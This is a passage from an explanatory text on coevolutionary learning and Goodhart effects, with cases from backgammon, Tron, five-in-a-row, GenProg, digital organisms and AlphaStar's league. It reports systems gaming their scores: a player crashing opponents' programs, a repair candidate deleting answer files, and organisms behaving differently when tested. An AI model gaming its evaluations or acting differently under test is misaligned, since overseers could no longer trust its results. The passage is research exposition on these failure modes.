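The comparison with cobras is imperfect in one respect. A bred cobra was never any use to the authorities, whereas the number of solvers a test defeats is a good guide to its value until about half of them fail it. Beyond that point, each further defeat leaves the test making fewer distinctions between solvers, which is extremal Goodhart. Tests keep getting harder past the halfway point because each defeat still earns a reward, as each cobra earned a bounty. The designer may see nothing wrong before then because the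 reward has so far matched the test's value.

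## Evolved players of backgammon, Tron and five-in-a-row

When both sides play the same game, every player is also a test for its rivals. In the 1990s, researchers evolved players this way for three games and got very different results. A backgammon player improved a great deal by playing slightly altered copies of itself. Players of the arcade game Tron tended to keep out of each other's way, so their designers brought in human opponents. A player of five-in-a-row won matches by crashing its opponents' programs.

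### One champion and one challenger

In backgammon, two players roll dice and move their pieces around the board in opposite directions. A player can hit an opponent's piece that stands alone and send it back to the start. The first player to get all their own pieces off the board wins.

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, evolved a neural network with 3,980 adjustable numbers, called weights. On each turn, the program lists the legal moves and picks the one that leads to the position the network rates highest. There is no population, only a champion whose weights all start at zero. Each generation has three steps:

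1. Add random noise to the champion's weights to make a challenger.
2. Play a few games between the two.
3. If the challenger wins enough of them, move the champion slightly towards it:

new champion = 0.95 × champion + 0.05 × challenger

In the first version, a challenger that won more than half the games replaced the champion. The networks improved quickly and then became mediocre. It can take hundreds of games to find out which of two similar players is better, so a lucky novice could replace a well-tested champion. Pollack and Blair called this the "Buster Douglas Effect", after the boxer who was world heavyweight champion for nine months in 1990.

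They added two safeguards. First, the players met in pairs of games with the same dice rolls and the order of play reversed, so two identical players would always win one game each. The challenger initially had to win at least three of four games. If the games were independent, an equally good challenger would do this 31% of the time. Pairing lowers that chance because similar players tend to split each pair.

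The second safeguard was to move the champion only 5% of the way towards a successful challenger. Since the challenger is the champion plus noise, each step adds 5% of that noise. After 20 successful challenges, the champion has moved by the average of 20 winning mutations. The expected movement is about the same as from one full replacement, but the random part is smaller by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. Changes that accompany a win by chance mostly cancel out, while changes that help tend to recur and add up. Unlike shrinking a lucky score towards the average, which corrects the estimate of a player's strength, the small step limits the damage a lucky player can do.

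### Progress against an outside opponent

Pollack and Blair measured progress against Pubeval, a moderately good public program that Gerald Tesauro of IBM had trained on human experts' preferences. Pubeval played no part in selection. The champion's win rate against it rose from 0% to about 33% in 20,000 generations and then began to falter.

Pollack and Blair were surprised that challengers succeeded more often as the champion improved. A small change to a good player usually produces another good player that makes mostly the same moves and may exploit a few of the champion's weaknesses. The champion could also drift because each challenge had so few games. They therefore required challengers to win five games out of six after generation 10,000 and seven out of eight after generation 70,000. If games were independent, an equally good challenger would have an 11% chance of meeting the first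 requirement and a 3.5% chance of meeting the second.

The champion of generation 100,000 won 40% of its games against Pubeval. Players sampled during the run also improved, with only small setbacks, against champions saved from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The players therefore improved against more than just their latest challengers, although a single outside program, Pubeval, is a narrow test.

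The results depended heavily on the schedule for raising the requirement. When Pollack and Blair repeated the run ten times with the same settings, only one of the ten players was competitive. In the other nine runs, the requirement seemed to have risen before challengers were succeeding often enough. Pollack and Blair then changed the rule, raising the requirement only when more than 15% of challenges had succeeded over 1,000 generations. All ten players evolved under this rule were competitive, though not quite as good as the original, whose schedule they had chosen by watching that run.

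They also tested whether an improving opponent helped. In a modified algorithm, the champion and the challenger each played a third program with the same dice, and the algorithm adjusted the champion only if it lost every game while the challenger won every game. Learning against a weak fixed opponent was fast at first and then slowed, while learning against a strong one was very slow at first and then sped up. When the current champion served as the third program, learning stayed fast and the final players were better than those from any fixed opponent. Each result is an average of only four runs, but the comparison changes little besides the opponent. The results support the idea that a moving proxy can help by keeping the chance of winning near 50%.

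### How strong was the evolved player?

Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, had also learned by playing itself. It used temporal difference learning, which adjusts a network's estimate of its winning chances during the game. A later version, with hand-designed features and deeper search, played at world-class level. Pollack and Blair believed their player was close to Tesauro's first version from 1992, and concluded that much of TD-Gammon's success came from the game itself and the coevolutionary set-up. They could not compare the two players directly because they had no access to the 1992 networks.

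Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, tested a 1992 network of almost the same design as the evolved players and found that it won nearly 56% of 10,000 games against Pubeval. The evolved players typically won about 40%, and the best of them won 45%. He estimated the difference in strength at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used for human players, roughly the gap between an average player and a world-class one.

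Tesauro suspected that the evolved network had learned only a linear evaluation, which adds up separate contributions from the pieces and cannot capture how they work together. Pubeval is built from linear evaluations, so a network that could use such combinations should beat it. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, his best player won 41% against Pubeval, and when progress stopped, its weights were still so small that it behaved almost linearly. If he is right, the limit came from the algorithm's search, not from a misleading score. He left open whether the method could learn more with extra time or a smaller network.

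The evolutionary algorithm also scored games slightly differently from real backgammon, counting only wins and losses. In real backgammon, severe defeats count double or triple, and players can raise the stakes during a game. Pollack and Blair noticed that this difference left weaknesses in the player. A player that risks a triple loss for a slightly better chance of winning would score well under their rules but could lose money under the usual ones.

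### How rivals settle for mediocrity

Self-play had failed in many other games, often because the players kept repeating the same kind of game. Pollack and Blair called such outcomes mediocre stable states and described them as Nash equilibria in a "meta-game of learning", in which a player's reward is to avoid being changed.

Two players that always draw get the same average score as two strong players that are evenly matched. In a game without draws, two players can get that same average by taking turns losing through bad opening moves. Researchers call this collusion, but it needs no agreement or intention, only a pattern of play that selection does not remove.

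Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, explain how players can also narrow the game. Suppose that two chess programs can both steer play towards a particular opening:

- The first program becomes good at the opening, so it gains by choosing it.
- The second program meets the opening often and becomes good at it too.
- The second program now also gains by choosing it, so the first has even more reason to specialise.

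Neither program learns to play anything else, and both may lose badly to an outsider who avoids the opening. If only the first program can choose the opening, that choice works less well as the second program improves, and the habit may disappear. Coevolution can break a narrow habit or strengthen it, depending partly on which players control the course of the game.

Blair and Pollack identify several features of backgammon that work against such habits:

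- Draws are impossible.
- The dice lead players into a wide variety of positions.
- Almost any position can eventually follow any other, so a single decisive move can't confine the rest of the game to familiar ground.
- There are several separate skills to improve, such as racing and blocking.
- A player that is behind can often recover, so it is hard to lose on purpose.

They measured the last feature by taking positions from the evolved champion's games against itself and playing each one out with 200 different dice sequences. While the two sides could still hit each other's pieces, the chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%. Randomness alone would not be enough. Monopoly also uses dice, but an early lead in buying property tends to grow, and a player far behind has little to learn from its later moves.

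This account is plausible but largely untested. Blair and Pollack inferred the helpful features from games in which coevolution had succeeded, and did not test them by removing them from backgammon one at a time. The figures for reversals also come from one network, and stronger players might allow fewer reversals.

Intransitivity also appeared in backgammon. When Pollack and Blair played every 5,000th champion against the others, the champion from generation 45,000 beat the one from 70,000, which beat the one from 85,000, which beat the one from 45,000. Each pair played 1,000 games, so luck could shift a win rate by one or two percentage points and create some of these loops between nearly equal players. Pollack and Blair suggest that real loops might help by preventing a small group of mediocre champions from staying on top.

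Ficici and Pollack also analysed these equilibria in 1998. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites them on the difficulty of keeping the two sides balanced, so that neither collapses and they don't both stop innovating. It also cites Moran and Pollack, who found in 2019 that mixing cooperation with competition can make evolved players more complex. Some cooperation between rivals may therefore be useful, although more complex players are not necessarily better.

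### Tron players meet people

In Tron, two players move at constant speed and leave solid trails. A player that runs into a trail loses. Pollack's group at Brandeis University had tried to evolve Tron players through self-play, but most runs ended in what the group called "live and let live", where each player drew a tight spiral and stayed as far from the other as possible. This state was stable but mediocre, because neither player learned to attack or to respond to an attack.

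In September 1997, the group put Tron on the internet, where visitors played against evolved programs called robots. A robot sensed the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions but could not tell where its opponent was. The server kept 100 robots and chose one at random for each game. A generation ended when every new robot had played at least ten games and every older robot had played at least five games in that generation. The server then replaced the ten worst robots.

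Visitors differed greatly in skill, so a simple win rate would have rewarded robots that happened to meet beginners. The group instead used this fitness function:

fitness of robot a = sum over people h of (share of games h lost to a − share of games h lost to all robots) × (1 − e^(−n/10))

Here n is the number of games that person h has played. Suppose a beginner loses 80% of games and an expert loses 20%. A robot that wins four out of five games against the beginner gains nothing, because that is the beginner's usual result. A robot that wins two out of five against the expert gains 0.2, before multiplying by the last factor. That factor gives less weight to people whose ability is still uncertain, and is about 0.1 after one game, 0.63 after ten and 0.95 after thirty.

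People played only a few hundred games a day, which is very few for an evolutionary algorithm, so a second program evolved new robots between generations at about 25,000 games an hour. Each of its 1,000 candidates played 25 opponents and scored more for beating those that rarely lost. Fifteen of the opponents were the robots with the highest fitness against people. The other ten came from the new candidates, and the program chose them partly for beating opponents that the rest could not beat. The ten best candidates joined the robots on the server.

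### What the human opponents added

Over the first 82 days, people played 37,295 games and the robots won 42% of them. The robots' win rate rose from about 28% to about 55%, even though the people were learning too. The robots won roughly 70% of people's first games but only about half of their tenth. Some of the people's improvement probably came from practice with the controls.

The group looked at the first ten games of everyone who had played at least ten, to separate the robots' improvement from the people's. The robots' win rate in those games rose from about 40% to nearly 74%. This comparison is reliable only if newcomers were equally good throughout the experiment. If the keenest Tron players found the site first, later newcomers would have been easier to beat, and the figures would exaggerate the robots' improvement.

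A single visitor could also distort the robots' overall win rate, which fell sharply around the 8,000th game, mostly because one person was playing a large share of the games. Unlike the win rate, the fitness function corrected for this by comparing each robot with others that had faced the same person.

Human opponents, unlike evolved ones, learned from one game to the next. The group expected that if the server kept sending the same robot, people would quickly work out how to beat it. The server changed the robot every game, which hid that weakness. The best robot won 87% of its 63 games, but people met it as one of 100 robots in random order. Luck probably contributed too, since this was the highest win rate among many. The robot followed a fairly simple program, going straight until an obstacle was closer than about 8% of the arena's width and then turning.

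The group concluded that scores from human users can break the tendency to collude. People had no reason to accept a peaceful spiral, and their results did not depend on what the robots had learned to expect from one another. But the group had also changed how it encoded the players and how it chose their automatic opponents. It did not run the new system without people, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from including them.

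Using human opponents can narrow the opponent gap when the designer wants a program that plays well against people, but it would not necessarily close the rules gap. If a robot had found a way to freeze the visitor's screen and the server had counted that as a win, the robot would have been rewarded for doing so.

### A move too far away to store

Such a failure happened in 1997, in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, describes it. The students' final project was a tournament of five-in-a-row, a version of tic-tac-toe played on an unlimited board. Most students wrote programs that searched through possible moves. One entry was an evolved neural network whose outputs gave the coordinates of its next move.

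The network's designers had used an exponential function to let it choose from a very wide range of coordinates, so it could place a piece very far from all the others. Evolution selected for this move because it immediately won many matches. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which the tournament counted as a forfeit.

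This is a rules gap if the designer wanted a good five-in-a-row player, because the distant move led to a win under the tournament's rules without helping to make a line of five. It also resembles metric manipulation, the form of causal Goodhart in the altered-grades example, because the move changed the match result without any improvement in play. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model the regulator intervenes, whereas here a candidate's behaviour changed the result and selection kept that behaviour.

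The case also involves an opponent gap. A program that stored only the occupied squares would not have crashed, and placing the distant piece would have wasted a turn. Adding a few such opponents might have removed the advantage without any change to the rules. Many coding errors, by contrast, benefit a player whatever its opponent does.

Lehman and colleagues place the story under "unintended debugging" rather than under fitness functions that fail to express what the experimenter wanted. This makes some sense, because the bug was in the opponents' programs and a crash can reasonably count as a loss. Whether the evolved player cheated depends on what the tournament was supposed to measure. If it was meant to find the most reliable program, the player exposed a real weakness.

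### Deleted answers, played-dead tests and surfed boxes

The collection's story about GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, helps to show what competition changes. GenProg scored candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and every candidate then received a perfect score. This is a clearer case of metric manipulation than the five-in-a-row exploit, but the candidate gained no advantage over the others. In five-in-a-row, every crash gave one player a win and the other a loss, so the exploit immediately improved its user's relative score.

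In an experiment with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, Charles Ofria wanted to prevent the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. The organisms had evolved not to replicate when they received the test environment's fixed inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly outside it.

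When Ofria made the test inputs match those of the normal environment, the organisms evolved to perform their speed-up tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. Organisms that happened to behave differently in the test had survived more often, though they had no knowledge of it.

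Evolution can also exploit errors in simulated physics. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks, and some swam at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts to take advantage of errors in the simulator's arithmetic. Sims also had creatures compete for control of a cube. Blair and Pollack count this as a success for coevolution, because species repeatedly overtook each other with new ways to reach the cube or block access to it.

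OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents of 2019 learned through reinforcement learning instead of evolution. In a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps, one team earned reward for staying hidden and the other for finding it. Hiders learned to build shelters, and seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. After the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place, seekers learned to stand on a box, grip it and ride it to the shelter. The simulator allowed this because agents could propel themselves even when they were not on the floor. Hiders then learned to lock the boxes too.

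The hiders' response made the trick less useful, even though nobody had corrected the simulator. But the rules gap remained, and the hiders now spent effort defending against something that a designer who wanted realistic movement would have ruled out.

### What 32 stories can show

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. The contributors mostly described their own work, and the organisers say the collection was fact-checked. The stories are good evidence that particular failures can happen, and many explain the mechanism well enough for another designer to check for it.

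These cases cannot show how often such failures happen, because nobody counted the runs that produced nothing strange, and both the contributors and the organisers were looking for surprises. Lehman and colleagues judge that the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for. Even if they are right, such mismatches could still be rare among all runs.

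The collection is also biased towards exploits that somebody noticed. Robert Feldt, who evolved a system for stopping aircraft on a carrier, became suspicious because nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. These solutions produced forces so large that the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero. A player that used a loophole to win 55% of its matches instead of 50% might have gone unnoticed, and so be missing from any such collection. Repeated experiments can show how often an outcome occurs, which the collection can't. Pollack and Blair, for example, found a competitive backgammon player in one of ten runs under one schedule and in all ten under another.

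## Archives of past opponents and the StarCraft league

The evolved backgammon champion shifted slightly toward each successful challenger but never had to beat its earlier versions again. Many designers instead keep an archive of past candidates, so that new candidates face both old and current opponents. This can stop a population from losing a skill it will need later. But keeping every past player soon becomes impractical, and which ones are worth keeping depends on what the designer counts as a solution.

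### One table, three solutions

Sevan Ficici, a coevolution researcher, argued that many failures come from a mismatch between the solution concept the designer has in mind and the one the algorithm's selection rule implements. For example, a population that plays rock-paper-scissors and breeds from the players with the best average result moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, finding what it selects for at every step. If the designer wanted a strategy that nobody can exploit, the answer is an equal mixture of the three, which this rule doesn't look for. Yo and de Jong therefore describe choosing the solution concept as the first step in designing a coevolutionary algorithm.

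The choice matters even in a very small problem. Suppose that four players face five tests and either solve or fail each one:

| Player | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Tests solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
| B | no | no | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| C | yes | no | no | yes | no | 2 |
| D | yes | yes | no | no | no | 2 |

If the designer wants the best average result, the solution is A.

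Pareto optimality treats each test as a separate objective. One player dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. A dominates D, but no player dominates A, B or C, so the solution consists of all three. C is included because it is the only player that solves both test 1 and test 4.

Suppose one side picks a player and the other picks a test to defeat it. In the Nash equilibrium, the first side picks A half the time, B half the time, and never C. This mixture solves every test with probability one half, and no other mixture guarantees as much, because only A solves test 3 and only B solves test 5.

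A designer who expects opponents drawn at random should want A, and one who expects opponents to look for weak spots should want the mixture. A designer who plans to keep searching may want C as well, since its unusual combination of skills could lead to a player that solves everything.

The solution concept also determines whether memory is enough to prevent decline. Ficici proved in *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution* (2005) that memory is enough when the goal is a Nash equilibrium, but not when the goal is the best average result.

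The reason is easiest to see in a symmetrical game where one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium mixture of all known strategies at least breaks even against each of them. When the search finds new strategies, the new equilibrium mixture at least breaks even against those as well as all the old ones. Choosing the player with the best average gives no such guarantee. In the table, B is best when the search has found only tests 4 and 5, A is best once it has found all five, and B would be best again if it found two more tests that only B could solve.

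### Past champions and shared credit

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced two of the field's standard remedies in the 1990s. One of them, the hall of fame, stores the best player of every generation, and current players play against a sample of these champions. Jaśkowski and Krawiec describe it in *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution* as one of the oldest and simplest archives.

A hall of fame does not guarantee progress. De Jong points out in *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* that this kind of archive selects players for their strength, even though they are meant to serve as tests that reveal differences between other players. A weak player with one unusual attack will never be the best of its generation, so it won't enter the hall of fame, even if it is the only opponent that would show whether later players can defend against that attack. The hall of fame can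 also fill up with near-copies if the population changes slowly. These weaknesses are consistent with the results for the predator and prey robots, which beat their own ancestral opponents but lost to robots evolved without the archive.

The second remedy, competitive fitness sharing, makes each opponent worth one point and divides that point among the players that beat it. In the table, three players solve test 1, so each gets a third of a point for it, while A gets a full point for test 3. The totals are 1.83 for A, 1.5 for B and 0.83 each for C and D. B, C and D all solve two tests, but B scores well above the other two because nobody else solves test 5. C and D still tie, although A solves both of D's tests and only one of C's.

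Sharing protects a rare skill only while the current opponents test for it. If test 5 disappears from the population, B's extra credit disappears too. A hall of fame can bring such an opponent back, so the two methods work well together.

Rosin also described an algorithm that does guarantee progress. It alternates between finding a first player that beats every second player in the archive and finding a second player that beats every first player. The algorithm requires an archive of unlimited size and, as De Jong notes, stalls if no first player can beat every opponent. With the five tests above, it would stall as soon as the archive contained tests 3 and 5, because no player solves both.

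### Archives that cannot go backwards

De Jong's Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive, or IPCA, accepts any improvement it can detect, even if the new player still fails many tests. It stores players and tests separately:

- A new player enters if no stored player dominates it and none has exactly the same results.
- A new test enters if the archive needs it to recognise that a new player is useful.
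- A stored player leaves when another player dominates it.
- Tests never leave.

The last rule is resource-intensive, but de Jong gives an example of what can happen without it. Suppose the only stored player solves test 1 and fails test 4. Test 1 now seems to be an easier version of test 4, so the algorithm drops test 1. The next player solves test 4 and fails test 1. It replaces the stored player because it does better on the one remaining test, and the ability to solve test 1 is lost. De Jong also considered keeping several layers of nearly-best players, along with the tests that separate them, and showed that no fixed number of layers always prevents such losses.

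IPCA guarantees that once a stored player can solve a set of stored tests, the archive will always contain a player that can solve all of them. A player leaves only when another does at least as well on every stored test. Each player that enters can solve a set of tests that no single player in the archive could solve before. The guarantee assumes that every test is either solved or failed, and that the search keeps supplying useful new players. If there are finitely many possible players and tests, and each has some chance of appearing, the archive eventually reaches the Pareto front for all possible tests.

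De Jong tested IPCA on a number game designed to make progress difficult. Players and tests were lists of three numbers, and a test checked a player only on the dimension where the test was highest. The program rounded all numbers down to a multiple of 0.25 before comparing them, so most small improvements did not affect the result. Each mutation added a value between −0.15 and 0.1, which made players worse on average. With the archive, the players' lowest number, averaged across 50 runs, rose steadily over 10,000 generations, while the same search without the archive quickly got worse. The player archive stayed small, but the test archive grew throughout.

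Jaśkowski and Krawiec tried to limit that growth by grouping tests of the same skill at different levels of difficulty. Their archive keeps one test from each group, plus those needed to tell the best players apart. It did better than IPCA and a layered variant on a class of number games like de Jong's. These games are built around a few separate skills, which favours an archive that groups tests by skill.

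*A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution* (Ficici and Pollack, 2003) describes the Nash memory, which stores two sets of strategies. The first set, N, holds the strategies in the current equilibrium mixture. The second, M, holds strategies outside the mixture that may be needed again. When a new strategy beats the mixture, the algorithm calculates a new equilibrium from that strategy and both sets.

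Rock-paper-scissors shows why the size of M matters. Suppose the memory starts with rock and the search then finds paper. The new mixture is pure paper, and rock moves to M. When the search finds scissors, which beats paper, the algorithm still has all three strategies, so it finds the equal mixture and the cycle ends. If M had been too small to keep rock, the new mixture would have been pure scissors, which rock beats, and the cycle could have continued. The mixture is certain to improve steadily only if M can grow without limit.

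The original Nash memory also requires both sides to have the same strategies available. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extended it to games where they don't. An equilibrium can need far fewer players than a Pareto front. In the table, it needs two instead of three. But de Jong warns that a game may have many equilibria, some consisting of dominated strategies, so reaching one doesn't ensure the best possible results.

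MaxSolve, another of de Jong's algorithms, is for designers who want the best average result. It stores a limited number of players. According to *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, it rejects duplicates and replaces the worst stored players with newcomers that do better. De Jong proved that its average result improves steadily and found it more efficient than IPCA on a test problem across a range of settings.

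If improvement means solving more of the tests found so far, this can be reconciled with Ficici's result that the best average need not keep improving. The number of those tests solved can keep rising while the share of all possible tests solved falls, as in the example with ten prey strategies.

### A guarantee without a deadline

None of these guarantees limits how long the improvement will take. Yo and de Jong raised this objection to the whole approach, noting that getting close enough to the solution might take an infeasible amount of time. An archive can only keep what the search finds. If the search produces nothing useful for a million generations, the guarantee still holds because the archive has not got worse.

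The archive can also slow the search. If it gains one test per generation and each newcomer must face them all, a newcomer in generation 10,000 needs 10,000 contests. Over the whole run, the number of contests grows with the square of the number of generations. Yo and de Jong addressed this by combining an archive with a fast search, which is why they compared scoring methods. The later time limits for Bilinear and for games such as Nim apply to particular games and to algorithms without these archives.

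An archive also preserves players that exploit loopholes, because IPCA's guarantee covers results under the rules as coded. If a five-in-a-row player wins by crashing its opponents' programs, no player that wins legitimately will dominate it, and IPCA will keep it for as long as the exploit works.

Knowing how much a population cycles also helps in deciding whether to keep an archive. In *Coevolving Game-Playing Agents*, Samothrakis, Lucas and colleagues (2013) proposed measurements for detecting cycles and an algorithm intended to minimise them. They tested these on Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's pieces. Each evolved player was a "weighted piece counter", which gives every square a value and prefers positions where its own pieces stand on the more valuable squares.

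Samothrakis and colleagues regard cycling, caused by intransitivity, as one of the main reasons coevolution produces mediocre players. Their algorithm found extremely strong piece counters, which supports their account. But piece counters are a narrow class of players because they cannot represent how pieces work together. Players that can look further ahead or judge whole positions might cycle more or less.

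### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used an archive on a much larger scale to train AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II. In this video game, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. Most strategies have a counter, which can itself be countered. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the training. Each agent was a neural network that first imitated human games and then improved through reinforcement learning, without breeding or mutation. But its opponents came from a growing population called the league.

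Twelve agents trained at once for 44 days, regularly adding frozen copies of themselves to the league, which grew to almost 900 players. The agents were of three types:

- The three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, were the ones DeepMind wanted to use. They played 35% of their games against the latest main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The other 15% were against old main agents that they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.
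- The three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. When one of them beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, it added a copy to the league and started again from the network that imitated people.
- The six league exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. They added a copy when they beat every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, and then had a one in four chance of starting again.

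DeepMind (2019) compared an exploiter to a friend who helps someone practise by exposing their flaws instead of trying to beat every possible opponent. The exploiters also earned their reward by winning, and their limited choice of opponents made them useful as tests. A main exploiter could succeed with a strategy that worked against the main agents, even if it would fail against most of the league.

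A new main exploiter would lose almost every game against an experienced main agent, so the two could easily have become disengaged. To prevent this, the exploiter played some of its games against earlier main agents when its chance of beating the current one was below 20%.

### Choosing opponents by how often they win

Under plain self-play, an agent faces only the latest agents. Fictitious self-play draws opponents from all past players with equal probability, which avoids cycles but wastes many games on players that the agent always beats. Vinyals and colleagues instead made the choice depend on x, the share of games that the agent wins against a given opponent:

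chance of drawing an opponent = f(x) for that opponent / sum of f(x) over all possible opponents

They used two versions of f. The usual one was (1 − x)^k, where a higher k concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. The other was x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. It has the same shape as the number of distinctions that a test makes between solvers. With three possible opponents and k = 2, the chances are:

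| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal chances | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

Main agents normally used the first version, and main exploiters used the second when they were struggling.

Focusing on hard opponents pushes the agent to fix weaknesses that few opponents exploit. Suppose that one of 900 past players has found a strategy that always beats the agent. If the agent meets all 900 equally often, this weakness lowers its average win rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, so training does little to correct it. If the agent mostly meets opponents that beat it, it has to learn a defence. Vinyals and colleagues describe this focus on hard opponents as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result, the kind of scoring that reached the equilibrium in Bilinear when average scoring did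 not.

### High ratings and forgotten opponents

Vinyals and colleagues compared the ways of choosing opponents in shorter training runs, using one race on one map and no exploiters. They measured each agent's Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents. Elo gives each player one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often each will beat the other. To measure forgetting, they recorded the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

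| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest agents only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, mostly the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half hardest past players | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play's rating is only 21 points below the best, which predicts a win rate of about 48% between the two. But its lowest win rate is 25 percentage points worse and below half, so at least one earlier version typically beat the current agent more often than not. A designer who looked only at the ratings would have had almost no reason to keep past opponents.

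Agents that played all past players equally had the opposite problem. They remembered how to beat old opponents but learned slowly, and they were rated 376 points below the self-play agents. Agents trained with the mixed method learned as quickly as the self-play agents and also remembered how to beat old opponents. Each rating came from 11,000 games, so luck in individual matches had little effect, but the games don't measure how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

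In further runs, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The league as a whole also became harder to exploit.

Human games made an even bigger difference. An agent trained without any human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for one that used all of it. Training started from these games, rewarded AlphaStar for following strategies taken from them, and penalized it for straying too far from human play. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that fights well with ground units will do worse at first if it tries air units, so it is very unlikely to discover a good air strategy by chance. Like de Jong's archives, the league could keep good strategies and use them as tests, but the strategies had to come from elsewhere.

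In the full league, the main agents improved steadily, while the main exploiters became less successful against them. The main agents also did better over time against opponents outside the league, which Vinyals and colleagues had trained to follow particular human strategies. They found about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved an exploiter and had win rates of at least 70% throughout, but only about 200 such cycles among main agents alone. The league was therefore highly intransitive, but newer main agents still consistently beat older ones.

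AlphaStar then played people online under anonymous accounts and ranked above 99.8% of active players with each of the three races. This is good evidence that the opponent gap was small for ordinary human play, but Vinyals and colleagues point out that the test did not measure whether someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. As in the Tron experiment, opponents had little chance to study the program. AlphaStar's main agents later proved vulnerable to some uncommon counter-strategies.

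A computer can win at StarCraft by giving orders much faster than any person, without the strategic skill that the game is supposed to test. The league could not correct this, so DeepMind had to change the rules. It limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it view the map through a movable camera, as people do. In the shorter runs, removing the limit on actions lowered the rating from 1,540 to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have spent their training on fine control of their units instead of learning varied strategies.

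### What a single rating hides

Elo ratings cannot represent intransitivity. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each in 70% of games, the best-fitting ratings are equal and predict even odds for every game. All three predictions are wrong by 20 percentage points, and playing more games won't correct them.

A rating also depends on which opponents are in the pool. In the rock-paper-scissors population where 80% of players chose rock, paper averaged 0.85 points per game. Elo ratings based on those games would rank paper first, although no strategy in the game is better than the others. Adding copies of a player that paper beats to the pool would raise paper's rating.

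David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging in 2018 to avoid this. It treats the table of results between players as a game, finds an equilibrium mixture of the players, and scores each player by its average result against that mixture. In the example, rock, paper and scissors each get a third of the weight, however many copies of rock there are, so they all score 0.5. Daub's report on AlphaStar, *A new Star is born*, also presents Nash averaging as less biased than Elo.

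Nash averaging has limits too. It can't rank the players in the equilibrium mixture, because they all get the same score, and it needs results for every pair of players. If no player in the pool uses the strategy that beats a given player, that player's score won't reflect the weakness. The method removes the bias caused by too many similar opponents, but not the part of the opponent gap caused by missing ones.

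The same idea can guide training. Policy-space response oracles, a framework that Marc Lanctot and colleagues published in 2017, repeats three steps:

1. Play the stored players against each other and record the results.
2. Calculate a mixture of them, such as a Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new player to do as well as possible against that mixture, and add it to the store.

This framework resembles a Nash memory, except that new players come from training instead of random mutation. Plain self-play is the special case where the mixture contains only the latest player, and fictitious self-play is the case where all past players have equal weight. Vinyals and colleagues consider the league a related method, with more specific targets for each type of agent.

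How much variety a population needs may depend on how good its players already are. Wojciech Czarnecki, who also worked on AlphaStar, and several colleagues argued in 2020 that real games are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies at that level beat each other in cycles. There are few ways to play extremely badly or almost perfectly, but many ways to play at middling skill, each with its own weakness. If this is right, a population needs the most variety in the middle of its training, when a small group of players is most likely to keep cycling through the same strategies without improving.

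The AlphaStar results fit this picture, since the strong main agents formed very few cycles. But the exploiters, unlike the main agents, trained to beat particular opponents, so lower skill may not explain their cycles. StarCraft is also so large that researchers can measure the shape only from a sample of strategies, and that sample depends on how they trained the players.

Recent work has tried to get some of the benefits of an archive with a simpler mechanism. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* judges progress between generations against a stored marker, which it replaces only when a new candidate meets set criteria. One of the method's settings depends on the size of the game and the structure of its equilibrium, which designers usually don't know in advance, so a controller adjusts it during the run using a signal that takes little computation. The signal is a proxy for stability and does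 not measure how close the players are to an equilibrium. The best robots Nolfi and Pagliuca evolved in 2025, by contrast, came from an algorithm that stored no past champions.

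## Core War programs evolved against their predecessors

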